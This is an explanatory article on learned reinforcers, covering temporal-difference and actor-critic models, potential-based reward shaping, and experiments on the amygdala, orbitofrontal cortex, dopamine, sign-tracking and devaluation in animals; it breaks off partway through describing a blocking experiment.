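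These amounts add up to 1, however long the test lasts, so the light strengthens pressing only as much as a single unexpected delivery of food would. The total is the light's starting value divided by the critic's learning rate. If the learning rate in the test were 0.1, the same light would provide a total of 5. A critic that learns slowly lets the light reinforce pressing for longer, but the light still eventually loses this effect.

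If the value of the starting situation is fixed at zero, pressing stops getting stronger but never gets weaker. Real rats press less as the test goes on, and the model can reproduce this if the critic also learns a value for the starting situation. If each press is a separate trial with the same learning rate of 0.5, the waiting rat expects 0.25 after the first press, so the second press earns 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The third earns 0.125 − 0.25 = −0.125, which weakens pressing, and over a long test the losses cancel the early gain.

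The light's ability to reinforce pressing also depends on the agent learning before it knows the outcome. In the simpler version, each press produces a positive error when the light comes on and an equal negative error when it goes off (0.5 and −0.5 on the first press). These sum to zero, so an agent that credited the press with the whole outcome would not learn to press. Sutton and Barto show that if the values stay fixed during an episode, the discounted errors always add up to the difference between the reward the agent got and the reward it expected at the start.

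Some agents with value functions work this way. *REINFORCE with baseline* adds up the reward at the end of the episode and uses the value function only to measure whether the total was better than expected. Sutton and Barto do not count its value function as a critic, because the algorithm never uses the value of the next state in place of reward still to come. An artificial agent can therefore learn that a cue predicts reward without the cue reinforcing its behaviour.

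### How well this fits animals

Sutton and Barto report a simulation of second-order conditioning in which a new cue precedes a trained one and no reward follows. The new cue first gains value, because the trained cue's arrival produces a positive error. It then loses that value as the trained cue loses its own. Animals show the same rise and fall. The fall is one reason second-order conditioning is hard to demonstrate unless the experimenter occasionally pairs the trained cue with the reward.

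The model also made a prediction that nobody had tested when the model appeared. Suppose an animal has learned that a cue predicts a puff of air to its eye, and the experimenter then adds a second cue that starts earlier. According to temporal-difference learning, the earlier cue should gain strength because it predicts the later one, and the later one should lose some. Ordinary blocking would instead leave the added cue with little strength. Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham confirmed the model's prediction in rabbits in 1987. Their experiment measured anticipation, though, so it is only indirect evidence about what animals will work for.

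The lever experiment on sensory preconditioning offers a more direct comparison. The rats pressed for the clicker only if the tone already had value when they first heard the two sounds together. The model predicts this, because if the tone has no value, d is zero and the clicker gains no value.

Even the rats that would not press for the clicker searched the food cup when they heard it. That search requires knowing which event leads to which. A simple critic can't represent this knowledge because it stores only one number for each cue.

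### A bonus that cancels and a bonus that does not

When an agent's goal is distant, engineers can add rewards for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*, but the agent may then pursue those rewards instead of the goal. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even if that loses the game.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state a number, F(s), called its *potential*, which might reflect how close the state is to the goal. On each step the agent receives its usual reward plus this bonus:

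bonus = gF(s′) − F(s)

To see why it is safe, add up the bonuses along a path of three steps, from s₀ to s₃, discounting the later ones as usual:

[gF(s₁) − F(s₀)] + g[gF(s₂) − F(s₁)] + g²[gF(s₃) − F(s₂)] = g³F(s₃) − F(s₀)

The terms for s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The same happens on a path of any length, leaving only the terms for the first and last states. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the total is −F(s₀) whatever the agent does. Every policy that starts from s₀ gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. If the task never ends, the final term shrinks towards zero as long as g is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

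The converse is also true in a sense. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any bonus of another form may change which policy is best unless the designer knows more about the task. (Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is harmless too.)

Suppose a dark square, a lit square and a goal lie in a row, and an agent starts on the dark square. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. To draw the agent towards the goal, one designer might add a bonus of 1 each time it steps onto the lit square. Another might instead give the lit square a potential of 1 and the dark square and goal a potential of 0. Stepping onto the lit square then adds a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and stepping back off it adds 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1.

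| What the agent does | Goal reward only | With the plain bonus | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the goal | 0.90 | 1.90 | 0.90 |
| Steps on, off and on again, then goes to the goal | 0.73 | 2.54 | 0.73 |
| Steps on and off for ever | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, the best policy never reaches the goal. With the potential-based bonus, the agent gains 0.9 for stepping onto the lit square and loses 1 for stepping off a step later. Discounting reduces that loss to 0.9, so each round trip adds nothing to the total. The totals match those for the goal reward alone because the agent starts on the dark square, whose potential is zero. If it had started on the lit square, every total would have been lower by 1, but the ranking would have been the same.

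Individual steps around a loop can still produce shaping reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common statement that a loop produces none. The guarantee covers only the discounted total, so an agent that looked only one step ahead could find the lit square attractive.

Giving the agent the plain bonus only once would stop it from collecting the bonus repeatedly. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which route the agent prefers. For example, if the lit square were off the shortest path, a large enough bonus would make the detour worthwhile.

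In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a nine-by-nine grid while seeing only the squares near them. In one condition, the agent received a bonus for every move closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away, so moving away did not cancel the bonus. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated that an agent stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever would collect about 2 in discounted bonuses, comparable to the reward for reaching the goal. None of the agents learned the task in 20 training runs with this bonus.

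### Predictions that guide learning and predictions written into the reward

The learned part of the critic's signal, gV(s′) − V(s), has the same form as the potential-based bonus, with the value function as the potential. When a cue raises the critic's prediction, the actor receives a positive signal before any reward arrives. If the reward doesn't come, the prediction falls and produces a negative signal that offsets the earlier one, although the actor may attribute that loss to a later action.

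Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares two agents that learn a value for each action in each state. One receives the potential-based bonus throughout training, while the other receives no bonus but starts with the potential included in its values. The two agents make the same updates, and under a broad class of rules for choosing actions they also behave identically. A potential therefore works like an initial guess about value, which experience can correct. Sutton and Barto recommend giving an agent such a guess directly instead of rewarding it for reaching subgoals.

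A plain bonus for a cue is not a guess about anything, because the agent really does receive it. Go back to the rat's lever and suppose that an engineer builds an artificial version. The engineer notices that the light has a value of 0.5 after three trials and decides to pay the agent 0.5 whenever the light comes on. The critic still learns that no food follows, and the light's value still falls towards zero. But each press now earns the payment plus whatever value the light has left:

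| Press | The light is only a prediction | The light also pays 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.501 |

In the left-hand column, the critic's prediction is wrong, and the effect disappears once learning corrects it. In the right-hand column, there is no mistake to correct because the light itself brings reward, so an agent that keeps turning it on forever is maximizing its reward. If the critic also learned a value for the situation before the press, the prediction error would shrink because the rewards had become expected, but pressing would still be the agent's best policy.

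The two cases can look alike at first, since in both a formerly neutral light strengthens a new response. They differ once the agent has had time to learn that the light no longer predicts food. Which case an artificial agent falls under depends on how its designers use the prediction. A critic's prediction only guides learning, whereas a reward model is a trained network whose prediction is used as the reward itself.

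A designer can also add a prediction to the reward without making it a lasting incentive, by using a potential-based bonus. The agent then gains reward when the prediction rises and loses it when the prediction falls. The prediction would become a lasting incentive if the agent could keep collecting the bonus without giving it back.

### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem concerns the best policy, but an agent in training may be far from it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow by leading the agent to explore the wrong places, even though the best policy stays the same.

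In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid with lava, for example, stepping into the lava ends the episode, so the lava's potential has to be zero. The other squares had negative potentials, lowest farthest from the goal. With a potential based on straight-line distance, a step into the lava about halfway along gave a bonus of roughly 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. The lava is still never the best choice, because the bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, and only success brings the goal reward. But an untrained agent hasn't learned this yet, and agents with this potential died in the lava more than twice as often early in training.

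A better potential, based on the shortest open path to the goal, made agents learn faster in the lava task. On a different grid, with a wall instead of lava and a narrower view for the agent, agents in some runs with the same potential got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that this happened because, with negative potentials and a discount factor below 1, an agent earns a small bonus on every step even if it stands still. They added a constant to the potentials, which turned this bonus into a penalty, but the loops remained and their cause is still unclear.

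The link between shaping and value estimates is also less exact in large systems. In principle, a critic can cancel a potential-based bonus completely by learning V − F instead of V. Its error is then:

[r + gF(s′) − F(s)] + g[V(s′) − F(s′)] − [V(s) − F(s)] = r + gV(s′) − V(s)

The actor gets the same training signal as it would without the bonus only if the critic can represent V − F accurately. Wiewiora's proof applies to agents that store a separate number for each state and action. Most modern agents use a neural network, in which an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* cautions against assuming that the equivalence still holds for such networks. In the grid task, the potential depended on the agent's position on the whole map, but the critic's input covered only the nearby squares, so it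 could not always compute how much to subtract.

A critic's values change during training, so a potential based on them changes too. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee still holds when the potential changes. But Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite experiments by Adamczyk and colleagues in which using an agent's own value estimates as the potential helped in some environments and made learning worse in others.

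An agent corrects a wrong prediction only if it keeps learning. In the lever example, the light gradually stopped acting as a reward because the critic halved the light's value each time it appeared without a reward. Suppose instead that learning stops after the third training trial and the agent chooses whichever action leads to the state with the highest value. The light's value then stays at 0.5. If no other available state has a higher value, the agent will keep turning on the light indefinitely, even though its reward function never included the light.

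## The brain circuits behind learned reinforcers

An actor-critic agent has one part that stores values, one that chooses actions and a training signal that adjusts both. The brain divides the work in a somewhat similar but messier way. The *basolateral amygdala*, deep in the temporal lobe, links a cue to the reward that came with it. The *orbitofrontal cortex*, just above the eyes, helps an animal work out what a cue is currently worth. Both connect with the *striatum*, a large structure that helps select actions, and particularly with its lower front part, the *nucleus accumbens*. Neurons in the midbrain release the chemical *dopamine* there, which affects how hard an animal works for a cue and probably also what the animal learns about the cue.

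### The amygdala

Experimenters often study a brain region by injecting a toxin that kills its neurons and seeing what the animal can no longer do. Fernando and colleagues review many such studies of the amygdala. Rats with damage to the basolateral part do badly on the new-response test and are slow to learn tasks in which cues must keep them working through long gaps between rewards. This holds whether the cue accompanied food, cocaine or sex. Yet in several studies, rats with the same damage could still approach a cue that predicted food. Learning that a light predicts food and working for the light therefore depend partly on different circuits.

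Damage to the *central nucleus*, a neighbouring part of the amygdala, has roughly the opposite effects. Rats with this damage often fail to develop the approach response but will still work for a learned reinforcer. The same difference appears with unpleasant cues. When one lever sometimes produced a shock and a cue, rats with basolateral damage pressed less overall but failed to shift to the safe lever.

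An experiment by Corbit and Balleine suggests what the basolateral amygdala contributes. Their rats learned to press one lever for pellets and another for sugar. Separately, the rats learned that one sound came before pellets and another before sugar. In healthy rats, the sugar sound then produced a large increase in pressing on the sugar lever and a small one on the pellet lever. Rats with basolateral damage lost the extra increase on the matching lever, whereas rats with central damage lost the general increase on both. The basolateral amygdala seems to connect a cue with a particular reward, and not just with something good. (The sounds in this experiment affected pressing that the rats had already learned, so it was not a test of reinforcement.)

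Amygdala damage affects learned reinforcers in monkeys as well as rats. In *The role of the primate amygdala in conditioned reinforcement* (2001), marmosets responded to produce a cue and, less often, food. When the experimenters left out the cue, healthy marmosets worked much less, but those with amygdala damage did not, as if the cue had not been affecting their behavior. The damaged animals also worked as well as healthy ones for food itself, even when each delivery required more responses, so they had not simply lost their appetite or the ability to respond. An earlier experiment, in which monkeys chose between visual stimuli, had suggested that the amygdala was unnecessary for learned reinforcement.

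### The orbitofrontal cortex

A cue can guide behaviour through a value the animal has stored or one it infers on the spot. *Orbitofrontal cortex supports behavior and learning using inferred but not cached values* (Jones, Esber and colleagues, 2012) separated the two with sensory preconditioning. The rats had learned directly that the second of two sounds led to food, but could only infer that the first did. Temporarily silencing the orbitofrontal cortex with a drug stopped them from responding to the first sound but not the second.

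Jones and colleagues found the same difference in learning. When they silenced the rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a directly trained cue could still block learning about a new cue, but a cue whose value the rats had to infer could not.

In 2003 Andrew Pears and colleagues found that marmosets with orbitofrontal damage were impaired in working for learned reinforcers, while marmosets with damage to another part of the frontal lobe were not. This is somewhat surprising, because the orbitofrontal cortex seems to supply the kind of value that failed to reinforce in Sharpe and colleagues' lever test, where rats would not press for a cue whose link to food they could only infer. A learned reinforcer may draw on both kinds of value, and the orbitofrontal cortex may matter when the animal works for a cue because of the particular food it brings to mind.

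The orbitofrontal cortex may also help make learning last. In *The Orbitofrontal Cortex Underlies Consolidation of Pavlovian Anticipatory Arousal Responses*, Hwang, Noble and colleagues (2025) compared four macaques with orbitofrontal damage and four without. They measured how much more an animal's pupils widened at a picture that predicted a large drink than at one that predicted none. They concluded that the orbitofrontal cortex helps turn this response into a lasting memory. However, wider pupils show anticipation, and the monkeys did not have to work for the picture, so the study does not show whether the picture had become rewarding in itself.

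### Amphetamine and the nucleus accumbens

Amphetamine makes neurons release more dopamine. In a 1984 experiment, thirsty rats learned that a light accompanied water and then got two new levers, neither of which delivered water. Pressing one of them sometimes turned on the light. Before each of four sessions, the experimenters injected a different dose of amphetamine, or an inactive fluid, through thin tubes into the rats' brains. Injections into the nucleus accumbens made the rats press the light lever more, and larger doses had a larger effect, but pressing on the other lever did not rise in the same way. Injections higher up in the striatum gave much more variable results, and injections into part of the thalamus had no effect.

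A second experiment tested whether it mattered what the light had previously signalled. For one group of rats, a light and tone together signalled water, for another they signalled its absence, and for a third they came at random. Amphetamine increased pressing for the light and tone only in the first group, so the drug did not simply make the rats more active or make them like any light and tone more.

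According to *Limbic-striatal interactions in reward-related processes* (1989), dopamine injected into the same area had a similar effect, and the boost from amphetamine disappeared if the experimenters had first destroyed the dopamine fibres there. Destroying those in the upper striatum made no difference.

The rats that had lost these fibres still seemed to remember the light's learned value. In a follow-up published in 1986, the experimenters gave them apomorphine, a drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors and so works without the missing fibres. The rats pressed again and preferred the lever that produced the light. Since apomorphine reached the whole brain and carried no information about lights or levers, the rats must have kept that information outside those fibres, plausibly in the amygdala. Dopamine in the accumbens appears to adjust the strength of the cue's effect.

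Later results make amphetamine's amplifying effect look less selective than the 1984 experiment suggested. *Amphetamine Administration into the Ventral Striatum Facilitates Behavioral Interaction with Unconditioned Visual Signals* reports that the drug also makes rats interact more with visual signals never paired with reward. In another of its experiments, which used no signals, rats could press a lever to deliver small amounts of amphetamine to the lower striatum. They gradually pressed more, but not reliably more on that lever than on the other one. Amphetamine can evidently make a light more attractive even when the light has no history of reward, so increased pressing under the drug is weak evidence that a cue is a learned reinforcer unless the experiment includes a comparison cue with a different history.

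### How the dopamine response moves from reward to cue

Most dopamine neurons sit in two neighbouring areas of the midbrain, the *ventral tegmental area* and the *substantia nigra*. The first sends dopamine mainly to the nucleus accumbens, and the second mainly to the upper striatum. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys. At first the neurons fired a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue predicted juice, the neurons fired a burst at the cue and no longer did so at the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, their firing dropped below normal at the time it was due.

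The dopamine response closely matches the error d in temporal-difference learning. The cue raises the expected reward, which makes d positive. When the expected juice arrives, d is zero, and when it doesn't, d is negative. Bech, Crochet and colleagues describe further evidence for this match in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023). The dopamine burst at the reward is larger if the reward is bigger than expected. A cue that is followed by juice only some of the time produces a smaller burst than one that always is, and the juice then produces its own burst when it comes.

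The brain may carry out the subtraction in the formula. The ventral tegmental area contains neurons that inhibit its dopamine neurons. In mice, these inhibitory neurons fire more when the animal expects more reward, whether or not the reward arrives. Artificially activating them reduced the dopamine response by subtraction.

Dopamine activity does not match reward prediction error perfectly. In monkeys the response to a fully predicted reward disappears, but in mice some of it usually remains. Bech and colleagues suggest that mice may be worse at judging when the reward is due or may have had less training. Dopamine neurons also have little room to signal a worse-than-expected outcome by firing less. Stauffer, Lak and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques*, recorded neurons that fired only about six times a second at rest, which leaves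 a small range between their resting rate and zero.

Simple versions of temporal-difference learning also predict that the response should move gradually back from the reward to the cue. For years experimenters saw the response shrink at the reward and grow at the cue, with little response in between. In 2022 Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues found a gradual shift in mice, but other laboratories have looked for one and not found it.

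### Switching on dopamine neurons

Recordings show when dopamine neurons fire but not what the firing does. *Optogenetics* lets researchers test this. They give the neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, then make them fire by sending pulses of laser light through a thin glass fibre in the brain.

Animals will work for these pulses. Mice learn to press a lever that stimulates their dopamine neurons, and some keep pressing even when each stimulation comes with a shock to the feet. Stimulation can also drive learning as an unexpected reward would. In a 2013 experiment, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons as an expected reward arrived. The rats learned about an added cue, which blocking would normally have prevented.

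Stauffer and colleagues had two macaques choose between pairs of unfamiliar images. Both images led to the same amount of juice, but one also led to light pulses that stimulated dopamine neurons. After about ten trials, the monkeys preferred that image. Light pulses on the other side of the brain, where the neurons lacked the light-sensitive protein, had no effect. In the one monkey whose neurons the researchers recorded during this task, six out of eight dopamine neurons responded more strongly to the image that predicted stimulation, just as dopamine neurons respond to cues for natural rewards. But stimulation continued throughout, so the monkeys may have chosen the image to get the stimulation rather than for the image itself.

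Activity in dopamine neurons of the ventral tegmental area can be enough to turn a neutral cue into a learned reinforcer. In 2018 Benjamin Saunders and colleagues repeatedly presented rats with a light and tone while stimulating their dopamine neurons for several seconds, without giving them food or water. Later the rats could press a lever that produced only the light and tone. Rats stimulated in the ventral tegmental area pressed the lever for this cue, and they had also started to approach it. Rats stimulated in the substantia nigra moved more vigorously when the cue came on, but it did not become a reinforcer for them.

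Wolff and Saunders (2024), in *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement*, tested whether cues, in turn, affect how strongly dopamine reinforces behavior. They studied 22 rats that could poke their noses into two ports. In one group, a poke into the active port triggered one second of laser stimulation of dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. In a second group, the poke also triggered a light in the port and a tone. A control group got the laser, light and tone, but their neurons lacked the light-sensitive protein, so the laser did not stimulate them.

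Over ten daily one-hour sessions, the rats that received only stimulation poked more than the controls, so dopamine activity could reinforce behaviour without any added cue. But the rats that also got the light and tone poked far more, some thousands of times in an hour. This difference appeared within the first ten minutes of the first session. These rats also often poked again while the laser was still on, though these extra pokes had no effect. The controls hardly poked, so the light and tone had little effect by themselves.

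The experimenters then turned off the laser, light and tone for five days. The rats trained with the cue still poked more than the others, but their poking fell faster relative to its earlier level. Wolff and Saunders take this to mean that these rats' behaviour had come to depend heavily on the cue.

The light and tone may have become learned reinforcers that added to the effect of the stimulation. They may also have worked by marking, which means making each poke more memorable. An effect that appears within ten minutes fits either explanation. A group that could still turn on the light and tone after the laser had stopped would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

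### Three readings of the dopamine signal

On the standard view, a dopamine burst is a temporal-difference error, and it adds value to whatever came before it. If so, the burst at a trained cue should be able to teach the animal about an earlier cue. Etienne Maes and colleagues tested this in 2020 with second-order conditioning in rats. When they briefly suppressed dopamine neurons at the start of the trained cue, the rats failed to learn about a new cue that came before it. But the trained cue could still block learning about other cues, so the rats still expected food despite the suppression. This is some of the best evidence that the burst at a cue is itself a training signal, as temporal-difference learning requires.

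In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed instead that animals learn mainly by looking back from a reward to what came before it, and that a dopamine burst marks an event whose causes are worth learning. Suppose a light comes on 100 times a day and food comes ten times, always just after the light. Only 10% of lights lead to food, but every food delivery follows a light, so an animal looking back from the food would find the light a good candidate for a cause, even though it is a poor predictor.

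The two accounts make different predictions. If mice get sugar water at random times, the first few deliveries should surprise them the most, so prediction errors should be largest then. Jeong and colleagues found that the dopamine response instead grew with repeated deliveries, as their model predicted. They also found that when the reward stopped, the dopamine response to the cue lasted longer than the mice's anticipation of it. This would happen if animals learn by looking back from rewards, because without rewards they have no occasion to revise what they learned.

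The effect of spacing also supports the retrospective model. In Burke and colleagues' experiment, animals needed fewer pairings to learn when the pairings were further apart, and their dopamine response to the cue developed after correspondingly fewer pairings. The retrospective model explains this directly, whereas a standard temporal-difference model needs an added rule that changes its learning rate.

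But a 2025 experiment by Lechen Qian and colleagues counts against the retrospective model. Mice learned that an odour predicted water, and then the researchers added extra water between trials. One group got the extra water without warning, and the other smelled a second odour before it. In both groups, a smaller share of all water deliveries now followed the first odour, so on the retrospective model the dopamine response to that odour should have fallen in both, but it fell only in the group that got no warning. A temporal-difference model can reproduce this result if the mice also learn a value for the time between trials. Extra water without warning makes that time more valuable, so the first odour is a smaller improvement when it arrives. If a second odour signals the extra water, most of the added value goes to that odour instead of to the time between trials.

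Temporal-difference learning can therefore still explain the findings, but the theory becomes less simple because its predictions depend on how the model represents waiting. It is also hard to refute if researchers can choose that representation after seeing the data. Qian and colleagues partly address this concern by showing that neural networks trained with temporal-difference errors developed similar representations without being given them.

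A third group of researchers thinks that dopamine can help animals learn without conveying value. In experiments published in 2020, Sharpe and colleagues briefly stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned which cues went together. The rats learned the connections better, but the earlier cues did not gain value of their own. On this reading, dopamine helps the rat learn that a light leads to food, and the rat responds to the light because it wants the food.

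Luke Coddington and colleagues argued in 2023 that dopamine instead sets how quickly an animal learns from its own actions. In actor-critic terms, dopamine would adjust the actor's learning rate without being the prediction error itself. In mice new to the task, the size of the dopamine response to reward correlated with how well they later learned to prepare for the reward, but not with how strongly their dopamine neurons came to respond to the cue.

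Some dopamine signals may be unrelated to reward. In 2025 Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues studied the rear of the striatum while mice learned to respond to sounds. Dopamine there tracked how unexpected an action was in the current situation, and it strengthened actions that the mice had repeated, regardless of how much reward those actions had brought. The researchers found that this signal could not produce reward-guided learning without the ordinary reward prediction error, but the two together made learned habits more stable.

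Differences in how strongly the researchers stimulated the neurons may partly explain why the experiments conflict. Samuel Millard and colleagues showed in 2024 that rats treated stimulation at 50 pulses a second as a reward in itself. At 20 pulses a second, which is closer to a natural prediction error, rats worked for stimulation only when every response produced it, and cues for the stimulation did not gain value. Wolff and Saunders used the lower rate and delivered stimulation after every response, so their results fit this pattern. Saunders and colleagues' 2018 experiment also used the lower rate but kept it up for about five seconds at a time, far longer than a natural burst. Their cue may have become a learned reinforcer because it predicted something the rats experienced as a reward, just as a cue for food would.

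Wolff and Saunders favour a mixed view, in which dopamine has some reinforcing value of its own and also helps assign value to cues and actions. This seems reasonable, because different dopamine neurons do different things. The temporal-difference interpretation remains the best single account of learned reinforcers, because it explains why an animal can learn about one cue from a dopamine burst at another. The experiments do not support the idea that every dopamine burst adds a stored value to whatever preceded it.

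### Sign-trackers and goal-trackers

Animals that have learned the same link between a cue and a reward can differ greatly in how the cue affects them. In *The Form of a Conditioned Stimulus Can Influence the Degree to Which …*, Meyer, Cogan and Robinson (2014) slid an illuminated lever into a rat's box for eight seconds and delivered a food pellet as the lever withdrew, whether or not the rat had touched it. After five days, 29 of the 47 rats were *sign-trackers*, which mostly ran to the lever and sniffed, nibbled and bit it. Another seven were *goal-trackers*, which glanced at the lever and went to the food cup to wait. The other 11 did some of each.

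Both kinds of rat had learned that the lever meant food, but sign-trackers worked harder for the lever itself. In a second experiment, with the food cup removed, the rats could make the lever appear for three seconds by poking their noses into a port, and sign-trackers poked more than goal-trackers did.

The difference between sign-trackers and goal-trackers disappeared when a tone came before each pellet. Every rat went to the food cup, and the two groups later worked equally hard to hear the tone.

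| | Sign-trackers | Goal-trackers |
|---|---|---|
| Where they go when the lever appears | To the lever | To the food cup |
| How much they work for the lever | More | Less |
| Where they go when the tone sounds | To the food cup | To the food cup |
| How much they work for the tone | The same | The same |

In a later experiment with 80 sign-trackers and 65 goal-trackers, Meyer and colleagues again found no difference in how well the tone worked for the two kinds of rat. The earlier experiment had only seven goal-trackers, too few to establish this on its own. To test whether goal-trackers simply attend to whatever happens last before the food, such as the sound of the lever withdrawing, they also played two sounds in a row before each pellet. All the rats worked more for the later sound, and goal-trackers favoured it no more than sign-trackers did.

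A cue's strength as a reinforcer therefore depends on the combination of cue and animal, not only on how well the cue predicts food. The Rescorla-Wagner rule and a simple critic both give each cue a single value, so neither explains why two rats that predict the pellet equally well differ in how hard they work for the lever.

Sign-trackers and goal-trackers also differ in their dopamine responses. In 2011 Shelly Flagel and colleagues measured dopamine in the accumbens while rats learned that a lever predicted food. The dopamine response moved from the food to the lever in sign-trackers but not in goal-trackers, even though goal-trackers had learned just as well that the lever predicted food. A drug that blocked dopamine during training prevented sign-trackers from learning their behavioral response, but goal-trackers still learned theirs. An animal can evidently learn that a cue predicts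 reward without the dopamine response moving to that cue. Defenders of the temporal-difference account can say that goal-trackers use a separate learning system, but then temporal-difference learning explains only some of what animals know about reward.

Going to the food cup does not always have the same cause, however. Meyer and colleagues note earlier research suggesting that goal-tracking depends on dopamine if the cue is a sound but not if it is a lever. They also gave some rats amphetamine before the test. The drug made both the lever and the tone more reinforcing, by about as much in goal-trackers as in sign-trackers, so its effect did not depend on how reinforcing the cue was to begin with.

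### Wanting and liking

Researchers explain sign-tracking with *incentive salience*, a motivational pull that a cue can acquire in addition to predicting reward. A cue with incentive salience attracts attention and draws the animal towards it. The animal will learn new actions to get the cue, which makes the cue a learned reinforcer, and will seek the reward more vigorously when the cue appears. The lever had more incentive salience for sign-trackers than for goal-trackers, although it predicted the reward equally well for both.

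Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, who developed the idea, call this pull *wanting* and distinguish it from *liking*, the pleasure of getting the reward. Wanting in this sense does not require a conscious desire or a plan. Hunger, thirst or a drug can immediately strengthen or weaken a cue's pull, whereas a cached value changes only as the animal learns.

Researchers have to judge an animal's pleasure from its behaviour. Rats lick their lips when sugar touches their tongues and gape at bitter tastes, much as human infants do. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in their striatum stop eating and starve unless someone feeds them. Yet when Berridge and Robinson put sugar in these rats' mouths, the rats licked their lips as usual, so they seemed to still like food that they made no effort to get.

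More dopamine has the opposite effect. In 2000 Cindy Wyvell and Berridge injected amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens of rats that had learned, in separate training, to press a lever for sugar and to associate a cue with sugar. In a test without sugar, the drug made the rats press much more while the cue was on. But it did not make them lick their lips more when they tasted sugar. If lip-licking is a fair measure of pleasure, dopamine can make a cue more motivating without making the reward more enjoyable.

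## Whether the signal is wanted for itself or for what it predicts

A cue can attract an animal strongly and still matter only because of the reward behind it. To find out whether a rat wants a light or the sugar that has always followed it, an experimenter can spoil the sugar after the rat has learned about the light but before it gets the lever. This is *devaluation*, and it usually goes as follows:

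1. The rat sees the light followed by sugar until it has learned the connection.
2. The rat eats the sugar with no light or lever present, and then gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. Rats soon refuse a food that they connect with sickness.
3. The rat gets a new lever that turns on the light. No sugar comes.

The rat should now press the lever only if it wants the light for itself, and not just as a means to sugar. Since the rat has never pressed the lever before, its pressing can't be a habit left over from when the sugar was good. The light also never accompanies the sickness, so the rat has no new reason to dislike it.

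### Pressing for a cue after its food is spoiled

Rigoli describes an experiment from *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation* (Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues, 2005) in which rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water, and then received lithium chloride with the sugar. The rats still learned to press a lever for the cue.

*Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations* (Burke, Franz and colleagues, 2007) reports the same result with flavoured sugar pellets. Over two to three weeks, 11 rats learned that a 30-second cue came before three pellets. Some of the rats then ate these pellets in their home cages for ten minutes and were immediately injected with lithium chloride, which made them sick. The others got their injections on the same days but ate the pellets on different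 days, so they were just as sick but had no reason to link the sickness to the pellets.

For the test, the experimenters removed the food cup and gave the rats a lever and a hanging chain. One of them produced the trained cue for one second, on average once every two responses, and the other produced a control cue. Over two or three half-hour sessions, the rats worked more for the trained cue, and spoiling the pellets made no detectable difference.

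Eleven rats in two groups are too few to rule out a moderate effect. But Burke and colleagues repeated the procedure with 12 more rats, which served as healthy controls in a study of amygdala damage, and again found no effect of devaluation. These rats' preference for the trained cue grew over the three days of testing.

### Whether the rats knew the food was bad

Rats don't always know that a food has lost its appeal until they taste it again. Rigoli describes an experiment by Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. One group then ate its fill. When the lever delivered nothing, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When it delivered food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials. Until then, they had eaten that food only while hungry, so they hadn't learned that it was worth less to them when they were full.

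Psychologists call this *incentive learning*, meaning that an animal learns what an outcome is worth in a new condition by experiencing it in that condition. The blog post *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* gives the example of the writer's children, who get grumpy rather than hungry after missing a meal and are then shocked at their first bite by how much they want the food.

Something similar seems to happen with illness. Nerz, Bond and colleagues, in *Reexposure to a Conditioned Reinforcer Following Outcome Elevation and Devaluation*, contrast two explanations of why rats stop working for a food that has made them sick. On the *signalling* hypothesis, the rat learns that the food predicts illness, so one bout of sickness should be enough to make it stop. On the *hedonic shift* hypothesis, the taste itself becomes unpleasant, and the rat discovers this only when it encounters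 the food again. Nerz and colleagues cite several experiments in which rats did not cut back their pressing until they had encountered the food again.

This matters for devaluation tests of learned reinforcers. A rat that got sick once and never tasted the sugar again might still value sugar as before when it reached the lever. We then couldn't tell from its pressing whether the light was wanted for itself or as a predictor of sugar. Burke and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating the sessions until the rats stopped eating the pellets, which took two or three sessions. After first getting sick, the rats therefore had at least one chance to try the food again and find that they disliked it.

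### A particular food and value in general

A cue may remind a rat of a particular food, or it may have a more general emotional effect that does not depend on which food follows. Burke and colleagues tested whether either kind of learning was enough to make a cue a reinforcer. Their evidence for the general kind was that rats pressed for a cue even after its food had become unappealing. To test the specific kind, they needed a cue that the rats connected with one flavour but that had little value of its own.

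They made one with *transreinforcer blocking*. The method needs two foods that rats like equally but can tell apart. Their rats ate similar amounts of banana pellets and of the other flavours, but after 20 minutes of eating one flavour they preferred a different one. Training then had two stages, which went like this for a rat that got banana and grape:

1. Light A came before banana pellets, and light B came before grape pellets.
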